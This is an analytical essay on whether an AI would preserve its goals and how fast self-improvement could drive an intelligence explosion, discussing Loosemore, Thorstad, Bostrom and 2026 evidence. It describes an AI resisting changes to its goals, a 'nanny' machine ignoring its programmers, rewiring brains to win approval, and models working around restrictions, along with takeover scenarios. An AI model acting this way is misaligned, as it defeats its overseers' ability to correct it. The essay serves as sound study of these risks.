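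Suppose a woman wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On Monday evening she can press a button that preserves this goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will wake up on Tuesday with no wish to paint the wall. She doesn't press it. She paints on Monday, as her goal requires, and stops on Tuesday because she no longer wants the wall to be blue. She seems never to have failed to pursue the goal while she had it.

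Philosophers had already debated whether giving up an end can satisfy instrumental rationality. On the wide-scope view, rationality requires only that a person's ends, intentions and beliefs about means fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that someone who intends an end but not the means she thinks necessary can then resolve the conflict by intending the means, dropping the end or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. Critics object that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two. But even if dropping an end is a good way to resolve a conflict, the woman with the button has no conflict until she decides not to press it.

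That suggests the best answer to the timing problem, which is that she makes her mistake on Monday evening. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and knows it won't be unless she presses the button, so she fails to take a necessary means to her goal. Southan, Ward and Semler reply that preserving a goal is unlike other means, because by the time the goal goes unachieved it is no longer hers. But means-irrationality is the failure to take the means, which can happen before the goal goes unachieved. If she had thrown away her only tin of paint on Monday, that would already have been irrational on Monday.

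The disagreement becomes clearer when the agent's goal is written as a utility function. Let s(t) be the state of the world at time t, U₀ the agent's present utility function and Uₜ the one it will have at time t. Two agents might then try to maximise different totals:

- Σ U₀(s(t)), which scores every future state by the agent's present goal
- Σ Uₜ(s(t)), which scores each state by whatever goal the agent has at the time

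An agent that maximises the first total will resist a change of goal unless the change serves its present goal, as in Häggström's case of the captured machine. An agent that maximises the second would readily adopt a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. Southan, Ward and Semler claim only that means-rationality doesn't forbid a superintelligence to abandon a goal, not that it would be like the second agent. But Omohundro and Bostrom have the first agent in mind, and so does Gallow, whose agents use their present desires to judge worlds in which those desires have changed. Someone who wants a wall to be blue is normally like the first agent, because she cares about the wall rather than her own record of success.

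The timing problem does show, however, that the argument for goal preservation applies only to agents whose present goals cover what happens after those goals are gone. Means-rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will have such goals. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, their argument shows only that a machine could drop a harmful goal without being irrational, and gives no reason to expect that it would.

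### The nanny with a dopamine drip

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) criticises a different step, from a harmless-sounding goal to a monstrous plan. In one scenario, people program a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another version, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore notes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

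Loosemore accepts that AI could become extremely powerful. Two years earlier, he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012) that an intelligence explosion is likely. But he objects to the assumption that the resulting machine would behave like the nanny.

He traces that assumption to a type of design he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system represents the world with symbols that each have a clear meaning, combines them into statements with degrees of truth, and breaks its goal statements down into plans that maximise expected utility. He thinks the frightening scenarios also depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine hardwired with this doctrine can treat a conclusion as only probable, but once it has reached one, it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, even when people point to strong evidence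 that it has.

Loosemore argues that an intelligent machine couldn't accept this doctrine. It would know that many of its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short. So it would know it was fallible while acting as if it were not. He says the nanny scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that its plan conflicts with their intentions and so must come from a design error.

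Loosemore's alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. Its behaviour doesn't derive from a few explicit statements, and no single constraint decides the outcome. The system would presumably reject a plan that scored well on pleasure but conflicted with people's protests, their wishes and most of what it knew about happiness. Loosemore says that the roughly seven billion human beings are working examples of this design, and that no logical AI has human-level general intelligence.

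He also predicts that a logical AI would make itself safe. It would notice the contradiction in its design, turn itself into a swarm relaxation system and secure the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions. He dismisses Omohundro's account of AI drives as moot, but he expects a machine to inspect its own design and remove any incoherence, which is one of the things Omohundro predicted.

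The standard reply is that the nanny could say "I don't care" without contradicting itself. Rob Bensinger made this point in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), a LessWrong post published the year before Loosemore's paper. A machine can know exactly what its designers meant without having the goal of doing it. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have made an error. The nanny could also admit that it might be wrong about whether the drip would produce the most of whatever its code rewards, but this would give it a reason to test the drip first, not to want something else.

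Loosemore's argument is stronger when the machine has to learn what its goal means. If its goal is human happiness and it is unsure what happiness is, the programmers' horror is good evidence that it has misunderstood. Builders could also require it to check with them before acting. According to Loosemore, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought such checking code was "an extremely good idea" but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would rewire them first. That is a fair question if the machine treats consultation as a rule, but a machine whose only goal is to maximise approval could rewire brains instead of asking permission.

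Whether an intelligent system would keep a harmful goal depends on what its builders have made it care about. Bensinger argues that they have to get this right before the machine becomes too powerful to correct, because only a machine that already cares about being safe will use its intelligence to become safer. The same problem affects Loosemore's prediction about self-modification, since a logical AI troubled by its own fallibility could become less certain of its conclusions and leave its goal alone. Swarm relaxation would make absurdly literal mistakes less likely, but it wouldn't guarantee good aims. Loosemore's seven billion human examples include con artists, who understand very well what their victims want and use that knowledge to cheat them.

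Today's leading models are neural networks, which are much closer to Loosemore's swarm systems than to his logical AI. They usually understand what people mean, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that the company's models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

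## How much would self-improvement achieve?

An agent could have every reason to improve itself and still not improve much. Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence would grow as fast and for as long as the singularity hypothesis requires, even if it approached the human level.

Thorstad begins with how much growth advocates of an intelligence explosion have in mind. Loosemore, one such advocate, and his co-author Goertzel set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times the human level. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Both are exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage each year. Most advocates assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can follow such a curve to the end. A model published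 in 1960 predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the total would level off at around 11 billion.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad's first reason is that the less plausible a claim is at the outset, the stronger the evidence for it must be. He thinks sustained hyperbolic growth starts out as a very implausible claim.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers and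 money. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold over that period. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same decline, because ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once.

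Third, a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects mining, factory construction and power generation to be slow parts of this kind. But a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of AI research into one, so this limit counts against an endless explosion much more than against a short and dramatic one.

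The fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms wide, and chips overheat if too much energy runs through them.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad adds that anyone who does say so must explain what they mean by "intelligent" and why more intelligence in that sense should bring a proportional gain in, for example, the ability to design machines.

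This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. If Lewis is right, neither Thorstad nor his opponents can show whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially. For self-improvement, the useful question is how much each gain adds to a machine's ability to do AI research.

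### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's model

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers proposes what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in skill at designing intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence would increase a thousandfold in about 73 generations. This would happen quickly if each generation took little time.

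Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average human. He says their design abilities differed fairly little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and can't show that returns would stay high through dozens of generations. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

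Bostrom's model is more explicit. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Let u be the system's capability, measured so that u = 1 when the system contributes as much effort to its own improvement as everyone else does. Total effort is then proportional to 1 + u. Bostrom also supposes that recalcitrance falls as capability rises, in proportion to 1/u. Dividing the first by the second gives

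du/dt = (ln 2/18) × u(1 + u)

where t is in months. The constant makes capability double every 18 months while the system's own contribution is still negligible. Starting from u = 1, the solution is u/(1 + u) = ½ × 2^(t/18). Capability doubles after 7.5 months. At 18 months the right-hand side equals 1, which the left-hand side can reach only if u is infinite.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that recalcitrance falls. If it stayed constant and growth started at the same speed, the equation would become du/dt = (ln 2/18) × (1 + u). The first doubling would then take 10.5 months instead of 7.5, and a thousandfold increase would take about 13.5 years instead of just under 18 months.

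Bostrom bases the assumption on history. He argues that if capability doubled every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, then each unit of improvement must have taken less effort as capability rose. Thorstad answers that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence and that effort rose eighteenfold.

The eighteenfold rise weakens Bostrom's assumption less than Thorstad suggests, because it is a rise in the effort needed for each doubling, and later doublings add far more transistors than earlier ones. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort needed for each additional transistor fell enormously, almost as fast as Bostrom's model requires. Thorstad's objection succeeds only if intelligence grew much more slowly than transistor counts, so it depends on his fifth reason, not on the effort that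 semiconductor research required.

Bostrom also gives five specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers might quickly simplify the first computer emulation of a brain, give a system a whole library to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think any of them would lead to superintelligence. The other two are that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might become a good enough general reasoner to take over its own improvement. Thorstad says these two merely restate what Bostrom needs to show.

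### When diminishing returns stop an explosion

Ideas can become harder to find without preventing an explosion, because a more capable machine also puts more effort into finding them. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to Iᵃ, where I is the machine's capability, and that the effort needed for each further percentage gain grows in proportion to Iᵇ. Then

dI/dt = k × I^(1 + a − b)

and each doubling of capability takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Returns diminish whenever b is greater than zero, but growth slows down only when b is greater than a. The table takes a = 1, so that doubling capability doubles research effort, and supposes that the first doubling takes a year.

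| b | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | About 40 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 2 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

All three rows have diminishing returns, but only the first produces an explosion. Thorstad's transistor figures imply that b is about 0.2, and growth would be explosive at that value if each doubling of transistors also doubled research effort. He would deny that it does, since a computer with twice as many transistors isn't twice as good a researcher. His evidence about intelligence therefore bears on both a and b, and the outcome depends on the difference between them.

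The raw formula has no ceiling, though a real system might approach one. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that a machine could improve forever without ever doubling its intelligence, if the first improvement added 50 percent of its original intelligence and each later one added half as much as the one before. The formula also sets no minimum length for a round of improvement. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. In a toy model from 1985 by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and reach infinity after four years. If every round needed at least a three-month training run, growth could not reach infinity in finite time, although it could still be extremely fast.

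Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson use a condition of this kind to answer Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They assume by default that research effort grows in proportion to effective computing power, which combines better hardware with more efficient software. This corresponds to a = 1. Growth then accelerates if the ratio of a to b, usually written r, is above 1.

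They take estimates of r from work by Ege Erdil and colleagues on past software research. One central estimate is 1.58 or 1.66, depending on the method, and one 90 percent interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42. With a = 1, each doubling would take about 16 percent longer than the last at the lower end of that interval, and about a third less time at the upper end. The evidence is therefore compatible with either an explosion or a gradual slowdown.

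The estimates also come from research done by humans, and AI systems doing research may differ. One critic objected that a thousand copies of the same system would share the same blind spots, whereas a thousand people bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer whom a company can duplicate as many times as it likes. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that hired more and more people would have to settle for weaker candidates. Ava's first few copies would probably be worth more than the same number of new employees, but this is much less clear for the ten-thousandth copy.

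Even ten thousand good researchers need computers to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that whether this limit prevents an explosion depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. If labour can replace it easily enough, software progress alone could drive an explosion. If the two are strong complements, like cooks and ovens, extra researchers soon add almost nothing. An explosion would then require returns so high that human researchers alone could have caused one, which the paper considers fairly implausible. Researchers could test this version of Thorstad's third reason.

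In their other reply, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI in ways that matter for safety. A tenfold increase in research speed that lasted two years would fall well short of the growth Thorstad argues against, but it would leave regulators very little time to respond.

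Thorstad had anticipated arguments for catastrophe that don't depend on an intelligence explosion, and thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI advances more slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so no single system is likely to dominate the world. Proponents would also have to explain how a system without extraordinary powers could plausibly destroy humanity. These are good objections to Bostrom's scenario, in which one machine takes over. They are weaker if many similar systems advance together and people come to depend on all of them.

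Thorstad argues that proponents of an explosion have to show that it is likely, and that they haven't. He doesn't claim that diminishing returns make it impossible. Putting the burden of proof on proponents seems fair for growth through many orders of magnitude, because a value of r above 1 today could fall below 1 long before a thousandfold gain. It is less persuasive against the weak version. Ordinary models of growth predict faster progress for a while once machines can do most AI research, so a sceptic also needs some reason to think it won't happen.

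### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Thorstad wrote when the slowing of Moore's law looked like a serious obstacle to AI, and he suggested that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable. Both points now look much weaker. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, about six times as fast as the cost of computing. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, and most of that saving can't have come from cheaper hardware.

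Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his account does not refute Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

Falling costs matter to the growth condition because they let a laboratory run more AI researchers of a given quality on the same budget. But they don't show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. Spending on AI research has also grown very quickly, and if progress is fast because effort is rising fast, its speed is weak evidence about the return on each unit of effort.

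The most direct evidence concerns how much AI already accelerates AI research. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI alone multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7, so that a year's worth took about seven months. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such an acceleration less than a 4 percent chance by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

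This is strong evidence that the feedback Good imagined has begun, and it makes the weak version of the hypothesis much more plausible than it was in 2024. It is much weaker evidence for the strong version, because a single increase to 1.7 times the old speed could be the start of an explosion or a step to a faster but steady pace. One of the forecasts in the update assumes that the factor was only 1.2 in May, which would suggest that it is still rising quickly, but two points can't establish a trend over many doublings. METR's underlying estimate is also uncertain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

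AI progress can accelerate without AI improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. It links the timing to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, both of which human researchers had introduced. Such discoveries can offset diminishing returns for a time, but nobody knows how many remain.

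### Large gains without a drive, and a drive without large gains

Whether an agent would try to improve itself is a separate question from how much it could gain. The earlier example shows why. The agent had 1,000 days to produce as many units as possible, and when each 5 percent upgrade took 10 days, it did best by spending most of its time upgrading. Suppose instead that each upgrade takes twice as long as the last: 10 days, then 20, 40 and 80.

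| Upgrades made | Days left to produce | Units a day | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 990 | 105 | 103,950 |
| 2 | 970 | 110.25 | about 106,943 |
| 3 | 930 | about 115.76 | about 107,659 |
| 4 | 850 | about 121.55 | about 103,318 |

The agent improves itself three times and stops. A 5 percent upgrade is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 21 times as many days left as the upgrade will take. For the fourth upgrade, it would need more than 1,680 days left, but it has only 930. Even if it started with a million days, it would stop after 13 upgrades, at less than twice its original speed.

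This agent has the motive that Omohundro described, but its abilities stay fairly ordinary. Thorstad could therefore be right to doubt an intelligence explosion even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right that agents would tend to seek self-improvement. His objection would still weaken their argument for catastrophe, because an agent that soon runs out of worthwhile upgrades may never become too powerful for people to control.

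AI systems could also improve themselves a great deal without any drive to do so. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". They do this work because a company assigned it to them and pays for the computers, so it isn't evidence that they want to improve themselves. An intelligence explosion of the kind that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes needs only someone who wants the research done, and at present the laboratories do. Gallow points out that an upgrade may not be worth what an agent gives up for it, but this wouldn't prevent such an explosion, because the agent would be working on its developers' goals and at their expense.
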